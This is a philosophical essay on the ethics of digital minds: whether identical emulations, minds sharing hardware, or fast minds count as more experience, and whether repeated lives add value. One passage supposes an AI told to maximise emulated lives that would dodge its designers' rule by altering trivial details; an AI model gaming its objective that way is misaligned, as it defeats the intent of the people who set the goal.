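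This result is uncomfortable because, if the mind has a toothache, a sheet of insulation doubles the amount of toothache without redirecting any current. We could avoid this by holding that the mind on thick wires had twice as much experience all along. But then a manufacturer who made a chip's wires half as thick would halve the experience of any mind that ran on it, and we would have to decide how much copper produces as much experience as a neuron. Unification avoids both problems because, on that view, there is one toothache throughout. This seems to be the best argument for Unification, though accepting Unification also means accepting its implications for torture.

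### Fractions of an experience

If insulation can turn one mind into two, what happens when the insulation is only partial? Bostrom considers two ways of adding it gradually.

An engineer could split the computer one part at a time. Splitting a single logic gate and immediately rejoining its outputs would add no experience, since one gate is much too simple to have any. But if the split covers more and more of the circuitry and lasts for a while, the extra circuits will eventually be extensive enough that they would produce some experience if they existed alone. Bostrom says that part of the experience then occurs twice. For example, there might be two toothaches but only one view out of the window, so each part still occurs a whole number of times.

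The engineer could instead split everything at once, using insulation that leaks. Bostrom models the leak as a probability P that a signal gets across. With P = 1 there is one computer, and with P = 0 there are two. For values in between, the experience as a whole may be partly duplicated, and Bostrom asks whether we should say there are, for instance, 1.78 experiences.

Bostrom points out that the same puzzle arises with a single computer if its parts are unreliable, so it may not be a good reason to give up Duplication. An AND gate is supposed to output 1 when both inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise. Suppose a computer's gates follow rules like this only 99% of the time, but on one lucky run every gate gives the right output. It isn't obvious whether the computer has really run the program or has only seemed to.

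Bostrom thinks that whether the machine ran the program on a lucky run depends on why its gates are unreliable. Each gate might be sound, but with a separate chance device that sometimes disables it. If no gate was disabled on this run, the machine ran the program. If some were disabled and gave the right outputs by accident, the machine only mimicked it. But the gates might instead be random by nature, with a 99% tendency to give the right output as the most basic fact about them. Then we can't explain the lucky run by saying that the gates were working properly this time.

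Bostrom imagines a series of computers built from gates of this kind, each slightly less reliable than the one before, from perfect gates to gates whose outputs have nothing to do with their inputs. Suppose that by luck every computer goes through the same states. The perfect machine has the experience and the completely random one has none. It would be strange if the experience vanished suddenly when reliability fell below, say, 93.7%. It can't disappear one part at a time either, because all parts of the machine are equally unreliable. So Bostrom concludes that the amount of experience falls smoothly while its character stays the same, and that a machine somewhere in the series might have 0.85 of an experience.

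A person with 0.85 of a toothache would feel exactly what anyone with a toothache feels. Bostrom says there is less pain in the same sense that there is less pain when one person has a toothache than when two people have identical ones.

If Bostrom is right, a well-known argument that silicon brains would be conscious becomes weaker. The philosopher David Chalmers imagines replacing a man's neurons with silicon chips that do the same jobs. If the man's experience faded along the way, his bright reds might become pale pinks while he went on calling them bright red, and Chalmers finds it hard to believe that a rational person could be so wrong about his own mind. But if experience can fade in quantity alone, the man would have nothing to notice. Bostrom concludes only that this argument doesn't rule out the possibility that silicon brains lack experience.

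The fraction itself is harder to accept than the claim that there is no sharp cut-off. Perhaps it is indeterminate whether an unreliable machine has run the program, as it can be indeterminate whether a man is bald. Bostrom considers this and suggests that we could then use fractions to make a blunt concept more precise, but he doesn't say which degree of reliability corresponds to 0.85. Schwitzgebel and Nelson (2025), in *When Counting Conscious Subjects, the Result Needn't Always Be a Determinate Whole Number*, similarly worry that it isn't obvious what would make a system 0.8 of a subject instead of some other fraction. They argue only that the number of subjects needn't be a definite whole number.

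Schwitzgebel and Nelson's own example involves connections instead of reliability. A large AI system orbits a planet and controls 200 robots on the surface, each with its own processor. If the connections are rich enough, there is plausibly one conscious subject with many bodies. If they are sparse, there are plausibly 201 subjects who send each other messages, or 200 if the orbiting system isn't conscious. It would be surprising if adding a single link turned 201 subjects into one, so some of the arrangements in between probably have no definite number. Schwitzgebel and Nelson add that calling such a system "101" subjects would make it sound too much like 101 ordinary people. They mention one theory of consciousness, integrated information theory, that always gives a whole number, but under that theory tiny changes in structure can change the count enormously.

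Unreliable gates are unlikely to matter much in practice. If gates were right 99% of the time, a computer would get through a thousand operations without error only about once in 23,000 attempts, and a mind would need vastly more operations. Any computer that can run an emulation must therefore be extremely reliable, so if Bostrom is right, the emulation's quantity of experience is presumably very close to one. Partial separation is a more practical concern, because programs today rarely run on a machine of their own.

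### Counting minds on shared hardware

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that studies AI welfare among other subjects, says the processors that run companies' chatbots are too expensive to reserve for one customer, so each works on many people's requests almost simultaneously. The next message in the same conversation may go to a different server. Rethink Priorities compares this to an agency of identical writers, any of whom may pick up your script and may add ten words to other people's scripts for every word added to yours.

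In *How many digital minds can dance on the streaming multiprocessors of a GPU cluster?* (2025), Derek Shiller, a philosopher at the organisation, asks what this means for the number of minds. He considers clusters of GPUs, chips that do many calculations in parallel. These clusters often interweave the computations for many different chats. Shiller assumes for the sake of argument that the computation behind one chat would be conscious if it ran alone. When a cluster interweaves many such computations, it may contain many minds, or at most one. He thinks both positions are coherent and sees no clear way to decide between them.

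The chats in Shiller's example have different contents, so his puzzle isn't limited to identical copies. A thousand emulations could live in different virtual cities and have different friends, but if they all ran on one cluster, we could still doubt that there were a thousand minds. Bostrom's test of independence supports counting a thousand, at least if the software keeps the runs separate, because changing what one emulation sees wouldn't affect the other 999. But Bostrom designed the test for circuits that had physically separated, and interwoven programs use the same circuits in turn.

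In *Neuromorphic Hardware and the Prospect of AI Enbrainment* (2026), Shiller gives a reason why this might matter. He calls a system "enbrained" to the degree that particular pieces of hardware do particular jobs for that system alone, over its whole life. Human brains are fairly enbrained, since each person's visual cortex works on vision for years and only for that person. Ordinary computers aren't, because the same processor may handle one layer of a neural network and then another, or run the same model on somebody else's input, while the data moves around in memory. Some philosophers hold that you survive only as long as the physical basis of your consciousness does. If so, a mind that keeps moving between processors might be a long series of different individuals.

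On that view, a cluster running a thousand emulations for a year could contain far more than a thousand individuals, each very short-lived. This needn't change the total amount of experience, because a year of experience divided among a million individuals still adds up to a year. The view that there is at most one mind is more likely to lower the total, since there might be only one stream of experience instead of the thousand assumed in the formula.

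If a thousand identical copies ran on shared hardware, an efficient operating system might detect that they were all about to do the same calculation, do it once, and send the result to all of them. If one copy's inputs changed, the system would start calculating for that copy separately. Each copy would therefore still respond to its own inputs, which is roughly what Bostrom's test requires, but only one calculation would take place while the inputs matched. It is hard to believe that such a machine would contain a thousand toothaches. If it contained only one, the ability to behave independently would not be enough to make an extra mind, and an operator who ordered a thousand copies would need to know how the software works before saying how many experiences there would be.

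Anyone estimating how many digital minds the world will have must decide how to handle this. Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, counts AI systems with observable traits such as agency, personality and intelligence. One of his methods considers possible uses for such systems, and another starts from trends in chip production and efficiency. To convert a quantity of chips into a number of minds, we have to decide how much computing one mind uses and whether minds that share a chip count separately. For a thousand emulations, the simplest way to avoid the doubt is to run each on its own machine.

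### What Unification does to the comparison

If Unification is true, N in the formula N × s × T must be the number of *different* streams of experience. The table gives the subjective years of experience that several arrangements produce in one calendar year, assuming that each copy has its own machine and that the fast mind never exactly repeats itself.

| Arrangement | Duplication | Unification |
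|---|---|---|
| One mind at a thousand times normal speed | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| A thousand identical copies | 1,000 | 1 |
| Ten groups, each of a hundred identical copies | 1,000 | 10 |
| A thousand copies that diverge immediately | 1,000 | 1,000 |

So Unification makes the fast mind a thousand times better than identical copies, if subjective time is the right measure of welfare. Unification makes no difference to copies whose experiences differ. Even Zuboff, who thinks diverging copies would all be the same person, doesn't think their lives would blend. He imagines cutting the link between the halves of your brain for an evening, so that one half listens to a wonderful concert while the other studies something dull. In his view, you would enjoy the concert and also suffer through the studying.

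Even if the copies stay identical through January and then diverge, Unification implies one month of experience for January and eleven months for each copy after that, or about 917 years in total. Since copies diverge by default, most realistic plans would lose little even if Unification were true.

A problem for Unification is that a very small difference between minds could be enough to give them separate experiences. Two strangers in different rooms whose headaches feel exactly alike surely have two headaches, so a defender of Unification has to compare everything each mind is experiencing at that moment, not just the headache. But then an operator could turn one headache into a thousand by showing each of a thousand identical copies a slightly different shade of wallpaper, though none of them would hurt any more or less than before. Duplication doesn't have this consequence, because on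 that view there were already a thousand headaches.

Duplication seems more likely than Unification, mainly because of what Unification implies about torture and evidence, though the split wire leaves some doubt. At 90% confidence in Duplication, a thousand identical copies have an expected total of 900.1 years, compared with 1,000 for the fast mind or for diverging copies. This calculation is right only if a second identical experience is worth as much as the first, which someone can deny while accepting that the second experience exists.

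It also assumes a universe that doesn't already contain every possible human experience. If ours does, then on Unification the fast mind's thousand years already exist somewhere too, and neither plan adds any new experience.

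## The same life run many times

If Duplication is true, a thousand identical copies have a thousand experiences where one mind would have one. But the thousandth experience might still add less value than the first, or none. In *Replication Ethics*, the physicist Adrian Kent (2019) explores this possibility with a choice between repeating one life and creating many different ones.

Alice, Bob and several other people are twenty-one and dying of a disease that has left their brains intact. There is just time to scan them, after which they could carry on living as emulations. Kent allows four options:

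- run Alice's life N times in parallel, on different computers at once
- run Alice's life N times in series, one run after another
- run the lives of N different people in parallel
- run the lives of N different people in series

All the lives would be equally good, and nothing that happens in them would affect the world outside the computers. The only reason to run them would be that they are worth living. Each person would live in virtual surroundings rich enough to seem full of other people. Readers who think such a life would be lonely or deluded can take "Alice" to mean a whole simulated community. Every run of Alice's life would be exactly the same, down to the random numbers, which would come from a list prepared in advance. No Alice would know about the others.

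Running Alice's life N times costs less than running N different lives, because it takes one scan instead of N and engineers have to optimize only one emulation. So if N runs of her life are as good as N different lives, we should spend the money on repeating hers.

Kent finds no reason to prefer running a life many times in parallel to running it in series. He assumes that every run finishes, though in practice a catastrophe might cut a long series short. Alice starts with the same twenty-one-year-old mind whenever somebody runs her, so she starts a later run with as many of our memories and attitudes as an earlier one. That removes one reason we might have to care more about people who live close to us in time. Kent also appeals to relativity. If two lives are so far apart in space that light couldn't get from one to the other, neither definitely comes first. Moving one of them slightly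 might make it definitely later, and it is hard to see why that would change what the two lives are worth.

Repetition can therefore reduce the value of speed as well as the value of copies. A machine running at a thousand times normal speed could run one year of Alice's life a thousand times in a calendar year. If subjective time is the right measure, then by Kent's reasoning this is exactly as good as a thousand machines running the year once each.

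### Futility and inferiority

If one run of Alice's life has value V and values add up, N runs are worth NV, the same as N different lives each worth V. Kent describes two views that reject this. Replication futility is the view that N runs are worth no more than one. Replication inferiority is the weaker view that N runs are worth less than N different lives.

Unification is an obvious reason to believe in futility, but Kent points out that someone can believe in futility without accepting Unification. They could think that each Alice has experiences of her own, but that once the universe contains her life, repeating it adds nothing, even for her.

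One reason to think identical lives are worth less than different ones is that most good things bring diminishing returns. We are less grateful for an eleventh orange than for the first. Kent admits that the usual explanation doesn't apply to Alice. We get tired of oranges because we eat them, but nobody outside the computers meets any of the Alices, and no Alice remembers having lived before. Still, he finds it hard to escape the feeling that it is less good to create a universe with a billion identical Alices than one with a billion different people. He would be happy to get an extra year of life as an emulation, but his gratitude for a promise to replicate that year as well would be "at best muted".

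The other reason to think that repeating the same life is inferior is fairness. Even if each run benefits Alice as much as the one before, it seems unjust to give her N lives when Bob and the others get none. This is a good reason to scan more people, but it doesn't help us choose between identical and diverging copies of one person, or between copying her and speeding her up, because Alice gets all the extra life in every case. For those choices, the argument that repetition is inferior has to rest on diminishing returns.

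### Copies that are almost identical

Kent argues that a trivial difference between repeated lives isn't enough to restore their full value. Suppose that once or twice in each emulated life, a glitch changes the shade of one pixel in the visual field, with no lasting effect. No two lives would then be identical, but such a tiny change can hardly affect their value much. So if exact repeats add little, near-repeats add little too. Believers in futility therefore don't have to say, as Unification implies, that different wallpaper makes a copy's happiness count.

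The argument also works in reverse. Someone who is sure that two people with almost identical lives both matter fully can infer that two people with exactly identical lives do too. Kent establishes only that value should not jump suddenly between an exact repeat and a near-repeat, which leaves open whether both are worth a lot or both a little.

He gives a practical reason to want a more precise rule. An AI system instructed to create as many emulated lives as possible would look for the human life that is easiest to emulate and run it everywhere. If its designers told it that identical lives don't count separately, it would change a few unimportant details and continue. They would have to specify how different two lives must be to count separately.

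Kent suggests starting with a distance d(L, L′) between any two lives L and L′. Lives that are close together should have similar values:

if d(L, L′) < ε, then |V(L) − V(L′)| < δ(ε),

where δ is a continuous function that equals zero at zero, so the permitted difference in value shrinks as the lives become more alike. He then wants a rule for the value of a whole set of lives that takes account of the distances between them. He doesn't supply one, but a simple rule for two lives that are each worth V would be

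V × (1 + g(d)),

where g(d) is the share of its value that the second life keeps. For very different lives g is 1. For exact repeats, futility makes it 0, and inferiority makes it something less than 1. Kent's argument about glitches means that g can't leap upwards as soon as d is greater than zero, but nothing in the argument settles how fast it climbs.

This rule leads to awkward comparisons. Kent asks whether one worker ant's life is much different from another's, and asks the same about cows, sheep, flatworms and amoebas. If sheep's lives are much alike, the millionth might add very little value. People aren't obviously exempt either. Kent quotes Malvina Reynolds's song "Little Boxes", in which doctors, lawyers and business executives all come out the same, and remarks that anyone happy to apply futility to them should consider applying it to their own group.

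Even a very varied species might produce near-repeats if its population grew large enough. Suppose we can divide the possible lives into a finite number of regions, each so small that any two lives in it count as near-repeats. A population larger than the number of regions must then include at least two lives that nearly repeat each other. Kent thinks this may require a larger population than could ever exist, and that we could reasonably treat the distance between any two people alive today as infinite for practical purposes. He warns that other measures of distance might become thinly disguised ways to dehumanise groups that somebody dislikes.

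### One copy for certain, or a gamble on a hundred

In the forum post *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies*, Wei Dai asks how much we would mind losing copies. In his example, you learn that you and everyone you know live in a simulation, and that 100 identical copies of it are running. The organisation that pays for the computers is almost out of money. It can either keep one copy running for certain and shut down the other 99, or take a bet with a 1% chance of saving all 100 and a 99% chance of losing them all.

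The expected number of surviving copies is one either way. If v(n) is the value of n copies, the sure option is worth v(1) and the bet is worth 0.01 × v(100). The two are equal if every copy counts in full. Dai prefers the sure option, expects most people would too, and infers that extra identical copies don't add much value.

One commenter replied that people might just be averse to risk. Another pointed out that we avoid risking money because the first hundred dollars are worth more to us than the last hundred, so risk aversion about copies would need the same kind of explanation. A bigger problem is that the bet will probably end the world as you know it. Many of us would still want to save one simulation for certain if the 100 simulations contained completely different people, so the preference may have more to do with the horror of losing everybody than with the low value of repeats.

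In a simpler case from the same discussion, nine identical Bobs and one Alice are all equally happy, and eight of the ten must die. The commenter would make sure that Alice lived, and most people would probably agree, though each Bob could complain that this raises his chance of dying from 80% to 89%. This case is better evidence for inferiority than Dai's bet, because somebody survives whatever we choose.

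Dai also sees that the intuition could imply too much. If losing copies hardly matters as long as one is left, and the universe is big enough to contain others just like you, then your own death should hardly matter either. Dai doesn't believe that, but has no theory to explain where the intuition stops applying.

### Replaying a universe

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2023), in *Repetition and Value in an Infinite Universe*, raises the same question about everything that exists. Imagine a universe that begins with a Big Bang, ends in a Big Crunch, and then happens all over again in exactly the same way. If the first run has value x, there are four simple views about what two runs are worth:

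| View | Value of two runs |
|---|---|
| Equal Value | x |
| Linear Value | 2x |
| Diminishing Returns | more than x but less than 2x |
| Loss of Value | less than x |

Equal Value corresponds to Kent's futility. Loss of Value goes further and implies that repeating a good universe makes things worse, perhaps by spoiling what was special about its happening once. Schwitzgebel feels the appeal of uniqueness, but wonders whether it comes from the way we price rare things. A billion *Mona Lisas* would each sell for very little, but we couldn't conclude from the low price that they would be less good to look at.

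His argument against Equal Value and Loss of Value concerns a goldfish that forgets everything after thirty seconds. It swims around a ring-shaped pool every two minutes, enjoying the same reeds and greeting the same fish as if for the first time. If we stop it halfway through its second lap or its billionth and explain that it has done all this before, it will still want to see what is around the next bend, and we would harm it by taking it out.

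The goldfish example is a good argument that repetition can be worth having for someone who is already alive. It less clearly supports starting another universe or another copy, because a copy that never begins isn't waiting to see what comes next. Schwitzgebel also doubts that your duplicates in a later universe would be you. But if the next copy does run, its pleasures will be as fresh to it as the goldfish's are to the goldfish, and anyone who calls the repetition futile has to explain why those pleasures are worth nothing.

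Schwitzgebel allows for Diminishing Returns, since later runs might reduce the value of the first. He adds that an endless series of runs would still have infinite value if the value added by each run didn't shrink towards zero.

### A thousand copies of Virgil

In the thirteenth century, Thomas Aquinas used the belief that variety is good in itself to explain why God made so many kinds of creature. In *Of God and His Creatures*, an English version of his *Summa contra Gentiles*, he argues that adding species does more for the good of the universe than adding individuals of one species. He also argues, in *Question 47* of the *Summa Theologiae*, that no single creature could adequately represent God's goodness. But his claim is about species, and Alice and Bob belong to the same one, so it doesn't imply that we should prefer one Alice and one Bob to two Alices.

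A passage in section 124 of Leibniz's *Theodicy* (1710) is closer to Kent's question. Leibniz thinks that only multiplying the same thing, however noble, would be a kind of poverty, and gives the example of a library with a thousand well-bound copies of Virgil. Nobody would want such a library because a reader gets nothing from the second copy that the first didn't provide. But an emulation is like the reader as well as the book. If a thousand people in different towns each own one Virgil, the other 999 copies don't make any owner's copy less valuable to them.

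The main objection to discounting repeated lives is that each life matters to the person who lives it, and matters no less because somebody else has one just like it. A reader of Forethought's newsletter put this in utilitarian terms, saying that from the point of view of the universe, a new happy person would be good however many similar minds already existed.

Forethought, the research organisation behind the newsletter, published the most detailed recent defence of variety, *The Saturation View* (2026), a draft by the philosopher William MacAskill. He compares a world of very different people, all with excellent lives, with a world of the same size where everyone is a copy of the best-off person in the first. The world of copies has more total welfare, a higher average and perfect equality, so most theories of population ethics rank it higher, but MacAskill thinks it is worse. He accepts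 that variety is useful for discovery and is a sensible hedge when we don't know what is valuable, but he doesn't think these reasons fully explain our preference for the varied world.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley objected that moving from the world of copies to the varied world makes some people worse off and nobody better off. MacAskill replied that anyone who values art or nature for its own sake faces the same objection, and that we make similar trade-offs within our own lives. If we could live an extremely long life and never get bored, most of us would still choose a range of wonderful experiences over repeating our single best moment forever, even though many moments would then be less good than they could have been.

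MacAskill suspects that the boundaries between people don't matter much morally, and the comparison with a single life is persuasive only if he is right. Within a life, one person has all the experiences and can be glad of their variety, whereas nobody has them all in a world of isolated emulations. Someone who thinks that a good thing must be good for somebody can therefore want variety in her own life and see no value in variety across a thousand separate ones.

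### Putting numbers on the discount

Suppose that each further repeat of a year is worth 99% of the one before. N runs are then worth

1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … + 0.99ᴺ⁻¹ = 100 × (1 − 0.99ᴺ)

times as much as one. A thousand runs come to 99.996, or about a hundred, and no number of runs can ever come to more than 100. In Dai's case, 100 copies would be worth 63.4 times as much as one, so the bet would be worth only 0.634 of a copy.

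The total depends heavily on the kind of discount. If the second run is worth half as much as the first, the third run a third as much, and so on, the early repeats lose value much faster. But the total grows without limit, even though the value of each new run shrinks towards zero.

| Identical runs | Full value | Each worth 99% of the last | kth run worth 1/k | Futility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
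| 10 | 10 | 9.6 | 2.9 | 1 |
| 100 | 100 | 63.4 | 5.2 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 100.0 | 7.5 | 1 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 100.0 | 14.4 | 1 |

MacAskill's theory, which he is developing with Christian Tarsney, has a discount of a more forgiving kind, and it provides the sort of rule that Kent wanted. It treats the possible types of experience as points on a map, with similar types close together. Each happy experience adds to the intensity I(s) at its own point and at points s nearby. A function φ turns intensity into brightness, rising more and more slowly towards a maximum, and the value of a happy world is the total brightness of the map:

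∫ C(s) φ(I(s)) dμ(s),

where C(s) is the most value available at s and μ measures the size of each part of the map. In a toy version, the map is a grid of nine cells with a maximum brightness of 1 each. Experiences of one type can light up at most six cells, so however many there are, their value stays below 6. A varied population can get close to 9.

To apply the theory, someone has to decide how far apart any two experiences are. The Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* objects to treating experience as a map that a planner can measure and score, because people find out what is worth caring about by living. MacAskill admits that the map may just be a device for organising our judgements about value. If so, we can't use it to work out whether two lives are too similar unless we already have an opinion about that.

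In the version he favours, brightness is nearly proportional to intensity until the number of similar experiences becomes enormous, possibly trillions of trillions of trillions. A second copy is worth almost as much as the first, and so is the thousandth. Someone can therefore dislike the idea of a universe full of identical minds and still think that a thousand identical copies are worth practically a thousand times as much as one.

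Any larger discount has implausible implications when the copies suffer. If each run counts for 99% as much as the one before, the thousandth counts for about 1/23,000 of the first. If the same rule applies to pain, an operator who is already torturing 999 identical copies would do almost no further wrong by torturing another. This is nearly as hard to believe as what Unification implied about torture. MacAskill regards his view's treatment of very bad worlds as the strongest argument against it.

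Discounting happiness but counting every pain in full also gives a strange result. Suppose each copy's year contains 10 units of happiness and 2 of pain. After the 99% discount, a thousand copies have about 100 units of happiness in total and 2,000 of pain. On this view, creating them would make the world worse, although each copy has a good life and is glad to have it.

Any discount for repeated runs must also specify which earlier runs count. If Alice's thousandth run is worth less because of the other 999, it should also be worth less if a stranger ran the same program a century ago. In an infinite universe, every human life has probably happened infinitely often, so a discount that counted runs at any distance or time would make every new life, Bob's as well as Alice's, worth nothing or almost nothing. Given these difficulties, it is safer to assume that each of a thousand copies has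 full or nearly full value, though this leaves our preference for saving Alice over a ninth Bob unexplained.

### Repetition inside one long life

Anyone who discounts repeated lives should also discount repetition within the fast mind's life. *Population Ethics and the Value of Variety*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that puzzles about populations resemble puzzles about how long one person should live. If the fast mind forgot everything each December and lived the same year again, she would live one year a thousand times. If each run is worth 99% of the one before, the thousand runs together are worth about a hundred times the first.

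Some philosophers would give her less. Ben Bramble, for example, holds that purely repeated pleasures add nothing to a person's life. *Non-Repeatable Hedonism Is False* (2019) presents a dilemma for his view. If repeated pains also add nothing, eternal pleasure can be no better for someone than eternal suffering. If repeated pains do count, pleasure and pain work in implausibly different ways. Discounting causes much the same difficulty for a thousand copies.

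A fast mind who keeps her memories can't repeat a year exactly, because each time she will be a year older and remember the previous times. But by Kent's reasoning about glitches, a difference that small shouldn't restore much value, and someone who remembers 400 similar years may also get bored. *The Immortal's Dilemma* (2015), a post on Schwitzgebel's blog, suggests that an endless life must eventually become either repetition without memory or a life so alien that you might wonder whether it was still yours. A thousand years is far short of forever, so she may avoid both, but she will need plenty of new things to do.

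Speed makes these harder to find. In her thousand subjective years, the outside world produces only one year of news, films and conversation. A one-hour phone call from a friend at normal speed takes about six weeks of her life, and a year of daily calls would take more than forty years. Unless she has other fast minds for company, or software that keeps generating new surroundings, many of her centuries may be much alike. A thousand copies at normal speed can each spend a year in a different place in the ordinary world.

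### How different the copies need to be

To compare the two plans fairly, we should look at the years people live after the copying. If we compared whole lives, the thousand copies would seem almost identical, since each is thirty-one and shares thirty years of memories with the rest. But those thirty years happened only once, before the copying. MacAskill also prefers to count experiences instead of whole lives, partly because a rule about whole lives would favour helping people with unusual lives over people who are worse off but more typical.

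The copies would match the fast mind's variety if their years differed from one another as much as hers do, but that may be impossible in a single year. By the age of 700 she could have become a very different person several times over, while the copies have had twelve months to diverge from the same starting point. In that time they can change their jobs and friends much more easily than their characters.

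But the copies don't need to match her exactly to be worth nearly as much. If each repeat is worth 99% as much as the one before, ten groups of a hundred identical copies are worth 634 years, provided the groups differ enough not to count as repeats. A hundred groups of ten are worth 956. So about a hundred clearly different ways of spending a year would bring the copies within 5% of a fast mind who never repeated herself. Her thousand years would also be worth 956 if they contained only a hundred kinds of year, each lived ten times.

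Ordinary life suggests what "clearly different" can reasonably mean. Most people's thirty-second year is a lot like their thirty-first, with the same home, job and friends, and nobody thinks it is nearly worthless for that reason. Copies who live in different cities and do different work should easily count as clearly different, because a standard strict enough to exclude them would also exclude most of a normal human life. A thousand copies answering slightly different emails in identical offices might not count, but then neither would one fast mind who answered them for a thousand years.

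## Living longer or living in several copies

Suppose that a year of any copy's life is worth as much as a year of the fast mind's. Most of us would still much rather have a thousand years for one person than a year each for a thousand people. The economist Robin Hanson considers a smaller version of this choice in *Live Long Or Wide?*. He borrows the idea from David Brin's novel *Kiln People*, in which people cheaply copy their minds into clay bodies that last about a day, then add the copies' memories to their own. If you made six copies on Monday, merged with them that night and slept for the rest of the week, you would remember having lived for seven days.

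Hanson asks us to accept that the copies really are you, and to imagine that they last ten years. You can then choose between two futures:

- a long life, in which you live for another 110 years
- a wide life, in which you make nine copies, all ten of you live for ten years, and the person who results from merging your memories lives for ten more

The long life and the wide life both contain 110 years of experience, since 10 × 10 + 10 = 110, but the wide life takes only twenty calendar years. Hanson suspects that most people would admire the long life more. He thinks this is because we imagine the distant future abstractly, which makes us more idealistic and less practical about it.

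He leans towards the wide life on practical grounds. You would see less of human history, but ten of you could start a business together and better prevent your death. You would also trade some later decades for extra earlier ones, which he says most people prefer.

### When the long life is a fast one

Several commenters on Hanson's post preferred the long life because they wanted to see new inventions, meet their grandchildren and find out how things turn out. One added that copying may improve during a long life, so you could eventually live in several copies as well.

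None of these reasons applies to a mind that lives its thousand years in one calendar year, because it sees only twelve months of history, as the copies do. One commenter said he would be indifferent between Hanson's two lives if technology, people and events were the same in both. He thought this condition very artificial, but a fast emulation comes close to meeting it.

Another commenter showed that you can see the future without living longer. Ten copies could each live for a year, spend nine years frozen and repeat the cycle for 110 calendar years. Each would be awake for eleven years, so together they would have 110 years of experience, spread over the same amount of history as the long life. This would be easy with emulations, because an operator can pause them.

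Accumulated knowledge is a better reason to prefer the fast mind, because she keeps her memories at any speed. In Hanson's long life, you have on average 55 years of experience since the choice to draw on, compared with about 14 in the wide life, where no copy has more than ten until the merger. In the standard comparison, the average is 500 years for the fast mind and six months for each copy. But the fast mind has to make most of her own discoveries, and experiments in the outside world would seem to her to run a thousand times slower, so she would do better in a field like mathematics than in one that depends on experiments, like marine biology.

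Some good things also take a long time. A thousand copies could each spend a year learning the cello, and none of them would play as well as someone who had practised for thirty years. *Life Extension versus Replacement* asks whether longevity itself might add to the welfare of a life, beyond the good and bad in its particular moments. Hedonists have to say no, because they think that only pleasure and pain count and that these always happen at particular times. Someone who values a long marriage for its length can disagree. But few of the things people now care about take more than a few decades, so this is a reason to avoid very short lives but not to want a single life of a thousand years. Ten minds running at a hundred times normal speed for a year could share the same thousand years of experience, with a century each.

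### Long and wide civilisations

Hanson and Katja Grace, in *Is Time Us, Space Them?*, make the same comparison between whole civilisations. One has a hundred thousand people living sustainably for a billion generations before going extinct. The other has a trillion people spread across a thousand planets but lasts only a hundred generations. Both contain a hundred trillion lives, but Hanson and Grace expect most people to find the long one more admirable.

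Hanson and Grace suggest that evolution made us see our contemporaries as rivals and our ancestors and descendants as allies. Siblings, for example, compete with one another far more than with their grandparents, and people who think they are clever would rather praise Newton than hear that somebody alive today is very smart. This would explain why we prefer a civilisation that lasts a long time to one with many people alive at once, which seems full of competitors. They are inclined to treat this preference as an accident of our origins, with no moral importance.

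In a note added in February 2025, Hanson wrote that a poll had finally confirmed the preference. He gave no figures, and a poll about what people prefer wouldn't show why. The descriptions may also have influenced people, since "sustainably" sounds positive and "only a hundred generations" negative. Some readers of the original post still preferred the wide civilisation because they thought it would achieve more.

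Hanson's two explanations for why we favour long lives predict different results in the standard comparison, where both plans end next December. If the reason is that we idealise the distant future, the preference should weaken. If it is that contemporaries seem like rivals, the preference should remain, since a thousand copies are all alive at once. A poll about fast minds and copies would help to distinguish between the two explanations.

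### Parfit's division

Copies might be rivals. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagines that surgeons transplant the two halves of his brain into two bodies, and that both people who wake up have his memories and character. He argues that he would be neither of them, because two different people can't both be him, and nothing about them could make him one instead of the other.

But Parfit denies that this is like dying. If only one of the transplants had worked, he would have survived, and the success of the other takes nothing away from his relation to the first person. In his words, "Two does not equal zero." He compares someone who fears division to a man who thinks that taking a drug to double his years of life would be death. The only difference is that after a division the extra years run concurrently.

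Parfit admits that the two people who result from his division might get in each other's way. If he most wants to write a certain book, both will want to write it, and it would be pointless for both to do so. The woman he loves would presumably love them both, but couldn't give each her undivided attention. But one could become a novelist and the other a philosopher, and each would be proud of the other. He also says the simplest reason to welcome division is that it doubles the years to be lived. Yet he concludes that division is about as good as ordinary survival, slightly better for some people and slightly worse for others.

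Kent finds this puzzling, because doubling your remaining years ought to be a large benefit and Parfit never explains why it matters so little. Kent takes this as a hint that Parfit was inclined towards replication futility, though he acknowledges that Parfit was mainly trying to show that division isn't death and may not have needed a precise answer. The hint is rather weak, because a novelist and a philosopher live different lives.

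Gustafsson and Kosonen (2022), in *Do Lefty and Righty Matter More Than Lefty Alone?*, argue that two survivors are better for you than one. They call the survivors Lefty and Righty, and compare three outcomes in which every year is equally good:

| Outcome | Lefty lives for | Righty lives for |
|---|---|---|
| Single Success | 40 years | – |
| One-and-a-Half Success | 40 years | 20 years |
| Double Success | 40 years | 40 years |

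If the transplant to Lefty had failed, twenty years of life for Righty would still have been better for you than death. So your relation to Righty is good for you, and Righty's existence doesn't make your relation to Lefty any worse. One-and-a-Half Success is therefore at least as good as Single Success. Double Success is better still, because Righty lives longer and nothing else changes.

Gustafsson and Kosonen argue against the view that dividing is worth the same to you as an even chance of becoming either survivor. On that view, Double Success is worth 40 years, no more than Single Success, and One-and-a-Half Success is worth only 30. A patient who knew that Righty would die early should therefore hope that Righty's transplant failed completely, which is hard to believe.

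But the argument shows only that more survivors are better, not how much better. Gustafsson and Kosonen point out that someone can accept it without thinking that the values of the survivors' lives add up. If they add up, becoming a digital person and then splitting many times would be extremely good for you. If they don't, you might reasonably prefer, for purely self-interested reasons, one life of a thousand years to a thousand lives of one year each.

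### How long one person lasts

Her preference for the long life also depends on whether the person who enjoys the last few centuries will be her in any sense she cares about. Parfit distinguishes two relations between the stages of a life. Psychological connectedness consists of direct links, such as remembering an experience, carrying out an earlier intention or keeping a desire. Two stages are strongly connected if they have at least half as many direct links as nearly every actual person has from one day to the next. Psychological continuity consists of overlapping chains of strong connectedness. You have few direct links to yourself at age six, but an unbroken chain connects that child to you.

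Parfit imagines people whose bodies last forever but whose direct psychological links last only a limited time, such as five hundred years. They are immortal in one sense, but he thinks they would have reason to talk about successive selves, as historians talk about Medieval and Tudor England.

Parfit thinks that connectedness and continuity both matter. The philosopher David Lewis went further and held that nobody survives without connectedness. *Is connectedess necessary to what matters in survival?* (2001) reports that Lewis accepted, as a consequence, that a body that lives long enough to outlast its psychological connections comes to belong to a different person. On his view, the fast mind's thousand years might be lived by several people in turn.

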